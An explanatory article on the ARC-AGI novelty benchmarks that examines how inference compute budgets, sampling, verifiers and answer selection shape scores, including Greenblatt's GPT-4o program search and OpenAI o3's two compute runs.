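# Compute budgets in benchmark results: what high-compute scores on novelty tests show about adaptation

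## Novelty tests and compute budgets

A novelty test is a benchmark of tasks that an AI system could not have prepared for, so recalling known solutions is not enough. The system has to adapt, that is, work out during the test how to do something new to it. The best-known series of such tests is ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that he and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, now maintains the tests, holds competitions on them and publishes the scores of commercial models.

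Scores on these tests depend partly on how much computation a system may use while it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a preview of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 76% of 100 unpublished ARC tasks with six tries at each. With 1,024 tries at each and about 172 times the computation, it solved 88%. These figures alone don't show whether the high-compute run adapted better or only tried more often. To tell which, a reader needs to know what an ARC task requires and what the budget measures.

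### An ARC task

An ARC task is a puzzle on coloured grids. The solver gets a few example pairs, each with an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule produces from it. It must then draw the output for a new input grid. The task below is invented and much smaller than most real ones. Digits stand for colours, with 0 for black and 5 for grey.

```
Example 1        Example 2        Example 3
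0 0 0 0          0 3 0 0          0 0 0 0
2 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          4 0 5 0
   becomes          becomes          becomes
0 0 0 0          0 3 3 3          0 0 0 0
2 2 2 2          0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0          4 4 5 0

New input
0 1 0 0
6 0 0 5
0 0 0 0
```

Example 1 fits several rules, including "fill the row with whatever colour is in it". Example 2 excludes that rule because the cell to the left of the 3 stays black. Example 3 suggests that grey blocks the fill. The simplest remaining rule is that a coloured cell spreads to the right until it meets a grey cell or the edge, which gives 0 1 1 1 in the top row of the answer, 6 6 6 5 in the middle row and a black row at the bottom. No example had two colours spreading at once, so a solver might be unsure whether both should spread.

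Real tasks follow the same plan. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the foundation's report on that year's competition, describes grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, with a median of three example pairs per task. The solver has two guesses for each new input (the 2019 version allowed three), and a guess counts only if every cell is right. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only notions that small children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

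A system may submit only two guesses, but this limit does not restrict how many candidates it generates first, and more compute lets it generate more. Blind guessing is hopeless even for the toy grid above, which has twelve cells with ten possible colours each and therefore a trillion possible outputs. But a system can first test a candidate rule on the three examples and, if the rule fails to reproduce them, discard it without using a guess. Whatever does this sorting is a verifier. With a good verifier, a system that proposes rules almost at random may still solve the task if it has enough compute to propose enough of them.

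### Three versions and their test sets

ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 corpus, consists of such puzzles, most of them with a single rule. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules. A task might combine several rules, require a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, or use a rule that changes with context. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) explain that they chose tasks on which exhaustive search would help less. They also tested the tasks on members of the public. Each task in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two people, and people took 2.7 minutes per task on average. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a later paper from the foundation, gives a longer time for ARC-AGI-2 tasks, about 300 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

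ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions or goal, so it has to find out by acting what its moves do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people.

Each version has public tasks and two hidden sets. The counts below come from *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), *ARC-AGI-3*, and *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a symbolic ARC solver.

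| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training tasks, 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training tasks, 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 games | 55 games | 55 games |

Developers build and practise on the public tasks. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their makers' servers, so the foundation has to send the tasks to those servers. The foundation requires the companies to agree to keep no data, but acknowledges that some leakage may still occur. The private set is for competition entries, which run offline on hardware the organisers control.

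The sets also come with different budgets. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run on the semi-private set at $10,000, or about $83 for each of the 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* reports that competition entries on the private set get 12 hours on four L4 GPUs, a modest data-centre chip. That comes to 24 minutes of one chip's time per task. Two ARC-AGI-2 scores may therefore rest on very different amounts of computation. The sets may also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize gives conflicting accounts for ARC-AGI-3, calling the public games easier than the hidden ones in its paper but harder than the semi-private ones in its testing policy.

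### Intelligence as efficiency with information

Whether extra tries should count against a system depends on what one wants the score to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced ARC, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He proposed to measure skill-acquisition efficiency instead: how much skill a system gains, given what it knew beforehand, how much it has seen since, and how far the test lies from what it has seen. In simplified form, each task contributes

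$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and a system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks is the average of these contributions. (The full formula also gives tasks different weights and averages over the courses of practice that a system might go through.)

Skill is how well the system performs on the task at the end. Priors are the part of the solution the system starts with, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training. Experience is the relevant information the system picks up while practising, so extra copies of an example add nothing. Generalization difficulty runs from zero to one. It is near zero when the shortest program that handles the practice material also handles the test, and near one when that program is almost no help on the test.

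Chollet defines priors, experience and generalization difficulty as amounts of information, using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. The formula has no term for how long that program takes to run, whether a second or a century. Chollet wrote that he had considered only efficiency with information, which he thought was the most useful angle for research at the time. He listed other factors that could be added as separate terms: the computation needed to run a learned skill, the computation needed to acquire it, and time, energy and risk.

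The 2019 formula gives a slightly odd result for o3's two runs. The model had the same training and saw the same examples in both, so priors and experience are constant while skill is higher in the run with 1,024 tries. By the formula, that run shows more intelligence, with no penalty for the extra computation. ARC Prize began requiring a cost figure beside every score at the time of those runs, but whether the definition itself should include computation is still disputed.

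Nobody calculates the full formula for an ARC score. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that performs a task, and Chollet listed his inability to quantify the generalization difficulty of ARC's tasks as one of the test's weaknesses. A published score is the share of tasks solved, which covers only the skill term. The test's design has to control the other terms through hidden tasks, few examples and elementary concepts. If a developer finds a way around the design, the score rises without any correction for those terms.

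### Solving a task and acquiring a skill

Chollet's definition of intelligence is about acquiring skills, and a correct grid is weak evidence of a skill. In his scheme, an intelligent system uses examples to produce a separate "skill program", which then handles whatever situations the task presents. The intelligence lies in producing the program. For the invented task above, the skill program would be the rule about spreading, and a person who has grasped it can apply it to a grid of any size, now or later.

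An ARC score measures much less than that. Chollet and colleagues tried candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 on people, and 68% of those tasks had one new input and another 29% had two. With so few inputs, a solver can get full marks using a rule that would fail on the next grid. Someone who believed that a colour spreads at most three cells would solve the invented task, because its grid is only four cells wide, but would go wrong on any wider grid. Brute-force search is especially prone to this error because it tries so many candidate rules that some will fit the examples by luck.

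The test also doesn't check whether the system retains anything afterwards. ARC Prize gives a model each ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task separately, and the model returns a grid without carrying any memory to the next task. Chollet's 2019 scheme didn't carry memory between tasks either. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests retention, because each game has several levels and the later ones require what the player learned in the earlier ones. But the player only has to retain it within one game, which takes a person minutes. A high score on any of the three versions is evidence that a system can work out the task it is given, but a different kind of test would be needed to show that it has gained a lasting skill.

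### What a budget counts

A benchmark score depends on compute used at two stages. Developers use training compute before the test to fit the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to data, and the system uses inference compute while it answers the test. Compute budgets on novelty tests nearly always cover only inference. ARC Prize, for instance, allows entrants to its verified leaderboard $10,000 of running costs but doesn't limit the compute used to pre-train the models they build on.

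The boundary between training and test-time compute is blurry. Some systems do test-time training, which means they update their weights on the test task's examples before they answer. This training counts toward the budget, so a high inference cost doesn't prove that a system used brute force. Developers can also move work out of the test. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model could repeatedly invent new tasks in the ARC format, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own reasoning, until it has covered the space of likely tasks so densely that it hardly needs to adapt. Chollet's formula would count all that practice in the denominator, which would lower the result. A chart of score against inference cost leaves the practice out, so the system looks both capable and cheap. A low inference cost therefore doesn't prove that a system adapts efficiently.

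Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) surveyed 82 approaches in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* and found that cost per task spans five orders of magnitude across systems. But testers state budgets in several units, none of which fully measures computation.

The simplest unit for a compute budget is the sample, one independent attempt by a model at a task. A sample count doesn't show how long each attempt runs or how the system chooses among its attempts. With the same budget of a thousand samples, a system's score can vary greatly depending on how reliable its verifier is.

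A count of tokens, the fragments of words in which language models read and write, measures the length of the reasoning but not the size of the model. A token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model. A token count also doesn't show how much of the reasoning the task required. *ARC Prize 2025*, by Chollet and colleagues, reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons at greater length, used 138,000.

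Leaderboards presumably use dollars because they make different systems comparable on one axis. But cost per task is computation multiplied by price, and prices can change when the computation doesn't. ARC Prize uses retail prices, not what the provider pays. o3's preview had no retail price when it was run, and the foundation has since changed its estimates. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, a blog post from the day of the announcement, Willison (2024) noted a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper run on the 400 public tasks. The foundation's table now lists $66,772 for the same run. For the cheaper run on the semi-private set, the table lists $26 a task, whereas Chollet and colleagues had estimated $200. In both cases the estimate changed but the computation did not. ARC Prize calls cost an "initial proxy for efficiency", which seems about right.

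Hardware time is harder to distort. If every entrant gets the same four chips for the same 12 hours, nobody can win by using more compute during the test, and the comparison among entrants is as fair as a compute budget can make it. That fairness does not extend to results from outside the test, because an hour on one chip does not convert neatly into an hour on another, or into tokens from a commercial model whose hardware is not public. The limit also does not count compute used in training.

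ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which are moves that affect the game. The foundation wants few of them because a player who tries everything uses many. Action counts are closer than dollars to Chollet's 2019 notion, since each move is a piece of experience. But they leave out computation entirely. Reasoning steps, tool calls and retries inside the model do not count as actions, so an agent that writes a hundred thousand tokens before pressing a key adds only one to its count.

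## Program search with thousands of candidates

In 2020 Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, hosted the first public competition on ARC. More than 900 teams entered, and the best solved about 20% of the 100 private tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, no entry that used deep learning scored above 1%, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored zero on the public evaluation tasks. The winning program relied on search and used no machine learning.

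### The 2020 winner

Its author, Johan Sokrates Wind, competed under the name icecuber. He wrote 142 small functions by hand, each of which turns one grid into another. A function might mirror a grid or crop it. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes how the program combines them. It applies the functions to a task's input grids, applies functions again to the results, and stores everything it produces as "pieces" in a graph. If a piece matches the example outputs, the program runs the chain of functions that produced it on the new input. If no piece matches exactly, the program's last step is to stack several pieces to get as close to the example outputs as it can.

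This method is limited by how fast the number of chains grows. With 142 functions, there are 20,164 chains of two steps, 2.9 million of three and 407 million of four. Each added step multiplies the compute needed by 142, unless the program can skip most of the chains. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) calls this combinatorial explosion the key challenge for program search.

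The amount of search a task needs depends on the functions the programmer supplies. Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, compared the 2020 winner with their own solver on 160 tasks about recolouring, moving and extending objects. Their solver treats a grid as a set of objects instead of a set of cells, and it has only 11 transformations. It solved 57 of the tasks and the winner solved 64, but when it found a solution, it had examined about a thousandth as many candidates as the winner. Xu and colleagues attribute the winner's larger set of transformations to the study of many more ARC tasks. In Chollet's terms, that set is a prior, because a person had worked out part of the solutions in advance.

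Such priors may not carry over to other tasks. When ARC Prize re-ran the 2020 program in 2024, it solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists several possible reasons for such gaps, including small test sets, uneven difficulty and overfitting to the public examples. Overfitting seems likely to explain part of this gap, because the program has so many hand-written functions.

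*ARC Prize 2024* also looked at all the 2020 entries together and found that at least one team had solved each of 49% of the private tasks. All these teams had used some form of brute-force search. The foundation concluded that much of ARC-AGI-1 was too open to brute force to carry a useful signal about general intelligence, and that a score of 49% had been technically achievable in 2020. The second claim is a bit generous. To score 49%, an entrant would have had to know, for each task, which of several hundred teams' answers to submit. The best single entry that used brute force reached 40%, in the 2024 competition. (Hand-written search has not died out since: AlexNot, a symbolic solver from 2026, runs very cheaply.)

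### Greenblatt's experiment with GPT-4o

In mid-2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replaced blind enumeration with a language model. He gave GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, a task's example pairs and asked it for up to 2,048 Python programs that would turn each input into its output. A Python interpreter ran every program on the examples, and GPT-4o debugged the most promising of those that failed. The system then selected the programs that did best on the examples and submitted their outputs for the new input.

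ARC Prize verified the result and published it beside two comparisons:

| System | Public evaluation set (400 tasks) | Semi-private set (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's search with GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| 2020 winner | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-4o answering directly | 9% | 5% |

Other accounts give a higher figure, and Trelis's *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* puts it at about 50%. In the verified results, the share of semi-private tasks the same model solved rose from 5% to 43% without further training. The standard error for a sample of 100 tasks is about five points here, so chance does not explain the gap. But the model's lead over hand-written functions did not last, since these reached 40% on the private set later that year.

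Greenblatt also measured how accuracy changed with the number of programs, k. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reproduces his chart, which shows accuracy rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of k, so each doubling of k adds about the same number of points. ARC Prize estimated that a search like his would need about 100 million programs per task to reach 85%, and would cost several million dollars for 100 tasks. Going from 43% at 2,048 programs to 85% at 100 million takes 15.6 doublings, which implies a gain of about 2.7 points per doubling.

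*ARC Prize 2024* concluded from this that, because a search can always score higher with more compute, a score should be attributed to an approach together with its compute budget. That is sound as a conclusion about reporting, but "always" is too strong. The estimate for 85% extrapolates the trend by a factor of nearly 50,000 in compute, and whether the trend would hold that far depends on how the number of right answers grows with the number of attempts.

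### From attempts to coverage

Suppose that a model solves a given task with probability $p$ on one attempt, and that its attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Averaged over the tasks in a test, this is the expected coverage. With $p$ at 0.1%, 8 samples give 0.8%, 1,000 samples give 63% and 8,000 give 99.97%. Someone who saw only the run with 8 samples would think the task far beyond the model, and someone who saw only the run with 8,000 would think it easy. (The formula does not quite describe Greenblatt's system, because a debugged program builds on an earlier one.)

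*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. The models it tested are now far out of date. Two small ones gained coverage with more samples, although neither learned anything between samples. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000 on a set of programming-contest problems, and the even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems.

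Coverage is an upper limit on the score. A system that has written one correct program and 7,999 wrong ones has covered the task, but it scores only if it submits the correct one. Brown and colleagues use "precision" for the ability to identify the correct program, which depends on the selection method.

### Majority voting

Voting, the simplest method, submits the most common answer among the samples. More samples make the count more accurate, but they do not change which answer the model tends to give. If 30% of a model's answers are right and the rest are spread over many different mistakes, voting will pick the right answer. But if 35% of the answers share one mistake, voting will pick that mistake, and more samples will make this more certain. ARC's two guesses help slightly, since the right grid may be the second most common answer.

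Voting therefore does little for the hard tasks that large budgets are meant to solve. If the model gets a task right in 0.1% of samples, 8,000 samples contain about eight right answers, while a wrong answer that it gives 1% of the time appears about 80 times.

Brown and colleagues found that a model produced right answers far more often than selection methods picked them out on mathematics problems with no automatic way to check answers. For Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage (the share of problems with at least one right answer among the samples) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They tried selecting answers by voting, with a reward model (a second model that scores answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. The largest gain any of these methods made over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41% of problems answered correctly. So the model had produced a right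 answer for nearly every problem, but the selection methods failed to pick one for more than half of them.

### Checking programs against the examples

Greenblatt's system could do better than vote, because each Python program can be tested on the examples. But some wrong programs also pass. In the invented task from the introduction, a colour spreads to the right until it meets a grey cell or the edge. A program that extends only the first coloured cell in the grid passes all three examples, because each has a single colour that spreads. The new input has two, so the program gets the top row right but doesn't extend the 6 in the middle row.

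Call the share of sampled programs that are right $r$, and the share that are wrong but pass the examples $q$. Among $k$ samples there will be about $kr$ right programs and $kq$ wrong ones that pass. If the system picks one of the passing programs at random, it is right with probability

$$\frac{kr}{kr+kq}=\frac{r}{r+q}.$$

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that some program passes, but it does not raise the chance that a passing program is right, because the number of samples cancels out. The table shows a task with $r$ at 0.1% and $q$ at 0.05%.

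| Samples | Chance that at least one program is right | Chance that a random pick from the passing programs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 52% |
| 8,000 | 99.97% | 67% |

At 8,000 samples the system has almost certainly generated a correct program, yet it still fails a third of the time, and another million samples would not help. The estimate that reaching 85% would take 100 million programs therefore needs some caution. ARC Prize's post on o1 says that accuracy keeps rising as long as the search has an external verifier that contains the answer, but an ARC task's examples are a weaker check.

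To raise the limit on its score, a system has to choose better among the programs that pass. One way is to prefer the shortest. DreamCoder, a program-writing system that Bober-Irizar and Banerjee adapted to ARC, tries simple programs first on the assumption that the shortest program that fits is most likely to be correct. A system can also combine checking with voting, which works when wrong programs disagree with each other on the new input. *Learning program synthesis with self-improving language models* (2025) presents SOAR, which samples and refines thousands of Python programs per task and ends with a majority vote. Submitting a second guess also helps. These methods all improve precision without making the model more likely to write a correct program.

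### What selection adds, in bits

A large number of samples can make a system look as if it had found something from nothing, and it is possible to put a limit on how much the selection contributed. The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right can never exceed $kp$. So if a system solves a task with probability $s$ when it may choose among $k$ samples, the model's chance on a single sample must have been at least $s/k$. In bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds of finding the answer by chance (strictly, of the probability), this becomes

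$$\log_2\frac{s}{p}\le\log_2 k.$$

Choosing one of N samples adds at most log₂ N bits of information, however good the verifier is. That limit is 11 bits for Greenblatt's 2,048 programs. According to ARC Prize, o3's two runs used 6 and 1,024 samples, so their limits are 2.6 and 10 bits.

The ten bits from selection are few compared with what a task requires. The invented task has a trillion possible outputs, so identifying the right one takes about 40 bits. A system that solves it half the time with 1,024 samples must have at least a 0.05% chance of success per sample, which is 500 million times the chance of a blind guess. The model therefore supplied about 29 bits, and selection supplied the other 10. A full grid of 30 by 30 cells has $10^{900}$ possible outputs, which corresponds to nearly 3,000 bits. Comparing the model with a blind guess overstates its contribution, however, because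 many tasks leave most of the grid unchanged, and a program that copies the input would get most of those bits right.

A fairer comparison is with blind enumeration of programs. A search that tries all 407 million four-step chains of the 142 functions from 2020 performs up to 28.6 bits of selection. If it succeeds, the result shows that a chain of four functions fits the task and that the examples were enough to pick it out. It shows nothing about a proposer's judgment, because the search tries every chain without a proposer. The rest of what the solution needed came from the person who chose the functions. With only 2,048 candidates, the search could not cover even the two-step chains. GPT-4o solved 43% of the semi-private tasks with that many programs, written in a general language where the number of possible programs is far larger, so it must already have given a correct program a reasonable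 probability on many of those tasks.

Knoop and Chollet stress what the two methods have in common. They treat Greenblatt's curve as an instance of brute force and point out that a person sees a couple of possible rules and checks them, without generating thousands. This is a good argument about efficiency, but it understates how much better the model's proposals were than blind guesses.

The bound shows that $p$ was high enough, but not why. A model may find a right program because it worked out the rule, or because its training data contained the task. ARC Prize notes that many language models have trained on GitHub, where solutions to the public tasks are available, which is a reason to give more weight to the semi-private score. The bound also covers only independent samples followed by a single choice. A system that revises its best candidates makes a new choice every round, and the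 bits add up. Ten rounds of picking the best of 32 allow 50 bits from only 320 samples. Greenblatt's debugging step did a little of this, and later refinement loops do much more.

### Why the curve is smooth

On a single task, coverage stays near zero until $k$ approaches $1/p$, climbs from 10% to 90% while the number of samples grows about 22-fold, and then stays near 100%. Coverage rises in a straight line against log compute only when a test mixes tasks of very different difficulty. The table below gives coverage for five imaginary tasks, each ten times harder than the one before.

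| Chance per sample | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| **Average** | **15%** | **35%** | **55%** | **75%** |

Every tenfold increase in samples adds 20 points to the average score, although no single task's score rises this steadily. The average rises because each increase makes slightly harder tasks solvable. On this interpretation, a gain of 2.7 points per doubling means that about 2.7% of the tasks become solvable each time the search doubles, and the trend continues only while there are slightly harder tasks left to solve.

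Brown and colleagues found that coverage often grew almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples, over several orders of magnitude. They fitted a slightly different curve, in which the logarithm of coverage follows a power law in the number of samples, $k$. This slow growth was puzzling because the chance of failure on any one problem should shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained it in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the same data on the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems. They confirmed that success on each problem approached certainty exponentially. The average rose slowly because of a tail of problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeded.

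They also proved when this happens. For large $k$,

$$-\log(\text{average success})\approx a\,k^{-b}$$

holds, under mild conditions, exactly when the number of problems with a very small $p$ varies as $p^{\,b-1}$. Near 100%, the left-hand side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. With $b$ at 0.3, for example, each doubling of the samples removes about 19% of what remains, and it takes some 2,000 times as many samples to cut the unsolved share to a tenth. The exponent therefore describes the mix of problems as that particular model finds them.

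A few attempts per problem can therefore largely predict the result of many. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the spread of single-attempt success rates and computed the curve from it. In tests on synthetic data, this recovered the exponent as accurately as the usual curve fitting did with 100 to 10,000 times the compute. Where such a forecast works, running many more attempts adds little knowledge about the model.

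A smooth curve does not show that a system is adapting, because blind enumeration can produce one too. Each extra step in a chain multiplies the compute required and lets the search solve tasks that need a chain of that length. Distinguishing adaptation from enumeration requires looking at how many candidates the system needs and who or what proposed them.

### What a score from program search supports

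Such a system reliably solves a task only when the proposer can generate a correct program and the verifier can identify it. All eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested failed to solve any of the programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 samples, perhaps because their training data had contained little code. No verifier could have helped, since there were no correct programs to select. The Llama model, by contrast, generated correct answers to almost all the mathematics problems, but there was no good way to identify them among the samples.

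How well program search performs also depends heavily on the model and the tasks. Trelis spent three months working on systems that write Python programs for the harder ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67% on its semi-private set, or two tasks out of 120. In February 2026, Imbue (2026), an AI company, self-reported a score of 95% on ARC-AGI-2 with a method that repeatedly mutates and selects code written by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both systems wrote programs and checked them, but the two runs differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison. A newer model and a loop that learns from failed attempts probably account for much of the difference in scores.

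Whether Greenblatt's 43% counts as adaptation depends on whether efficiency is measured in information or computation. For each new task, his system used only the examples a person would get, and when it solved a task, it found a working rule that no one had given it. Chollet's 2019 definition ignores computation, so the discarded programs don't count against the system. They do affect what can be inferred about GPT-4o from the score. To solve a task half the time, a system that draws 2,048 independent samples needs only a 0.03% chance of success per sample, while one that draws ten needs 6.7%.

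## OpenAI's o3 at two compute levels

Six months after Greenblatt's experiment, OpenAI's o3 used six samples per task to beat the 43% he had scored with up to 2,048. o3 is a reasoning model, so it writes a long chain of thought in ordinary text before it answers. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and ARC Prize presented its scores at the event. Those scores came from a preview, and the o3 that OpenAI released four months later was a different model.

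ARC Prize ran the preview on two sets of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and now lists the results as follows:

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 | not given |
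| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 | not given |

The scores on 100 tasks aren't whole numbers because some tasks have several new inputs, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explained in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024).

### What the extra tokens bought

Dividing the total tokens by the number of tasks and samples gives the average length of an attempt. On the semi-private set, this was about 55,800 tokens with 6 samples and 55,700 with 1,024, or roughly 40,000 words in both runs. The high-compute run therefore made more attempts of about the same length. It had 171 times as many samples but took only about ten times as long per task, so many of them presumably ran in parallel.

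On the public set, the same division gives about 46,000 tokens per sample in the smaller run and 23,000 in the larger one. The attempts in the larger run may have been half as long, but the ratio is so close to two that the run may instead have drawn 512 samples per task rather than the listed 1,024. ARC Prize doesn't comment on the difference, so the semi-private runs are the safer basis for calculation.

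The next table, calculated from those two runs, compares the tasks o3 solved using six samples with the additional tasks it solved using 1,024.

| | With 6 samples | Added by going to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 100 | 75.7 | 11.8 |
| Tokens per solved task | 440,000 | 480 million |
| Cost per solved task | $35 | $38,000 |

Going from 6 samples to 1,024 takes 7.4 doublings, so the score on the semi-private set rose by an average of about 1.6 points per doubling. Two measurements aren't enough to tell whether it rose steadily, and it might have levelled off at 200 samples, in which case about four-fifths of the tokens added nothing to the score. The larger run roughly halved the share of unsolved tasks on both test sets, from 24.3% to 12.5% on the semi-private set and from 17.2% to 8.5% on the public one.

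With only 100 tasks, these scores are fairly rough. The standard error is about 4.3 points for the 75.7% score and 3.3 points for the 87.5% score, which gives 95% ranges of about 67–84% and 81–94%. The ranges overlap slightly, but both runs used the same tasks, so the comparison is more precise than the overlap suggests. If the larger run solved every task that the smaller one did, the standard error of the gain is about 3.2 points. The gain could then plausibly be from 5 to 18 points, or 0.7 to 2.4 points per doubling of compute. Results on the public set, which has four times as many tasks, make it very unlikely that the gain was luck.

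Mitchell thought 100 tasks were too few for strong conclusions, which is a fair objection to comparing o3's two runs. But 100 tasks are enough to show that o3 improved on its predecessor, o1, which scored at most 32% on the same set. o3's 75.7% is about seven standard errors higher.

### Three prices for the same tokens

ARC Prize estimates the preview's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used by another model's price per token, and has changed this reference price twice.

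| Date of estimate | Reference model | Price per million tokens | Per task, 6 samples | Per task, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | not stated | $60 | $20 | $3,460 |
| March 2025 | o1-pro | $600 | $200 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

The first two prices per million tokens and the $34,200 figure are calculated from other figures. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) still lists the original costs, which were $2,012 for the smaller semi-private run and about $346,000 for the larger one. The larger cost is 172 times the smaller, which matches the ratio of computation that ARC Prize reported.

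The switch to the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, raised every estimate tenfold. Mike Knoop of ARC Prize told TechCrunch that o1-pro was a closer comparison because of how much computation it used at test time (*OpenAI’s o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, reprinted in Business Ghana). The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier argued that o3's cost made its score less impressive, and many people had replied that the price would soon fall. Ord (2025) found in April that it had instead risen tenfold. The following December, ARC Prize switched to the much lower price of o3-pro, which brought the estimates close to their original levels.

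ARC Prize seems not to have updated one row of its results after the last price change. The smaller public run used 111 million tokens, which at $80 per million would cost about $8,900, or $22 per task. ARC Prize still lists $66,772, or $167 per task, which is ten times the $6,677 it first reported for the run. The listed cost works out to about $600 per million tokens, the o1-pro price. As a result, the larger public run appears to have cost 11 times as much as the smaller one, although it used 86 times as many tokens. In the ARC-AGI-2 paper, Chollet and colleagues give a different out-of-date figure of $20,000 per task for the 1,024-sample run, which doesn't match any of the three prices.

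The smaller semi-private run took first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard because it cost less than the $10,000 limit, but at o1-pro's price it would have cost about $20,100. Each additional task the larger run solved cost about $29,000, $288,000 or $38,000, depending on the price used.

### Training, selection and the choice of budgets

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training set (300 tasks) and gave no further details. The hidden tasks have other rules, so the model couldn't recall the answers. But practice can teach a model how to read grids written as text and which kinds of rule the puzzle writers tend to use. ARC Prize couldn't test a version without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it contributed to the scores. The two runs used the same model, so the training can't explain the gap between them, but it complicates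 any comparison with o1 or GPT-4o.

OpenAI also hasn't said how o3 chose its answers. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* says that the foundation had to set a number of samples separately from the reasoning effort, and describes voting or another form of consensus as the usual way to combine samples. Mitchell understood that o3 submitted the most common answer. Chollet guessed that a second model evaluated lines of reasoning.

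How the final answers were chosen matters a lot for the larger run. If a model gets a task right in 20% of its samples and its wrong answers are all different, a vote with two guesses finds the right answer about 48% of the time with six samples and almost every time with 1,024. But more samples don't help a vote when two wrong answers are each more common than the right one. So if o3 voted, the extra samples mainly showed more accurately which answers the model already favoured. If it had a good evaluator, they may have let it solve tasks that it almost never got right in a single attempt.

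OpenAI also chose the two compute levels. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord objected that ARC Prize's chart never showed o1 and o3 at the same cost. The smaller o3 run used more than ten times the inference compute of o1's low setting, and the larger run used more than a thousand times. Without overlapping costs, a reader can't tell whether o3 scored higher because it was a better model or because it used more computation. Ord drew a rough trend line through each model's results and thought o3 probably did better for its cost, but he called the data weak evidence. He wanted developers to test old and new models at overlapping budgets and to plot brute force and human performance on the same chart.

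Ord also expressed the cost as time. He inferred from past trends that the cost of a given result fell about fourfold a year, at which rate the larger run would take about five years to become economical. He therefore thought o3 showed what five years of ordinary progress would bring, and that the public was wrong to see it as three months of progress. His warning about comparing at equal cost has held up better than this forecast, since later models matched the score cheaply much sooner than he expected.

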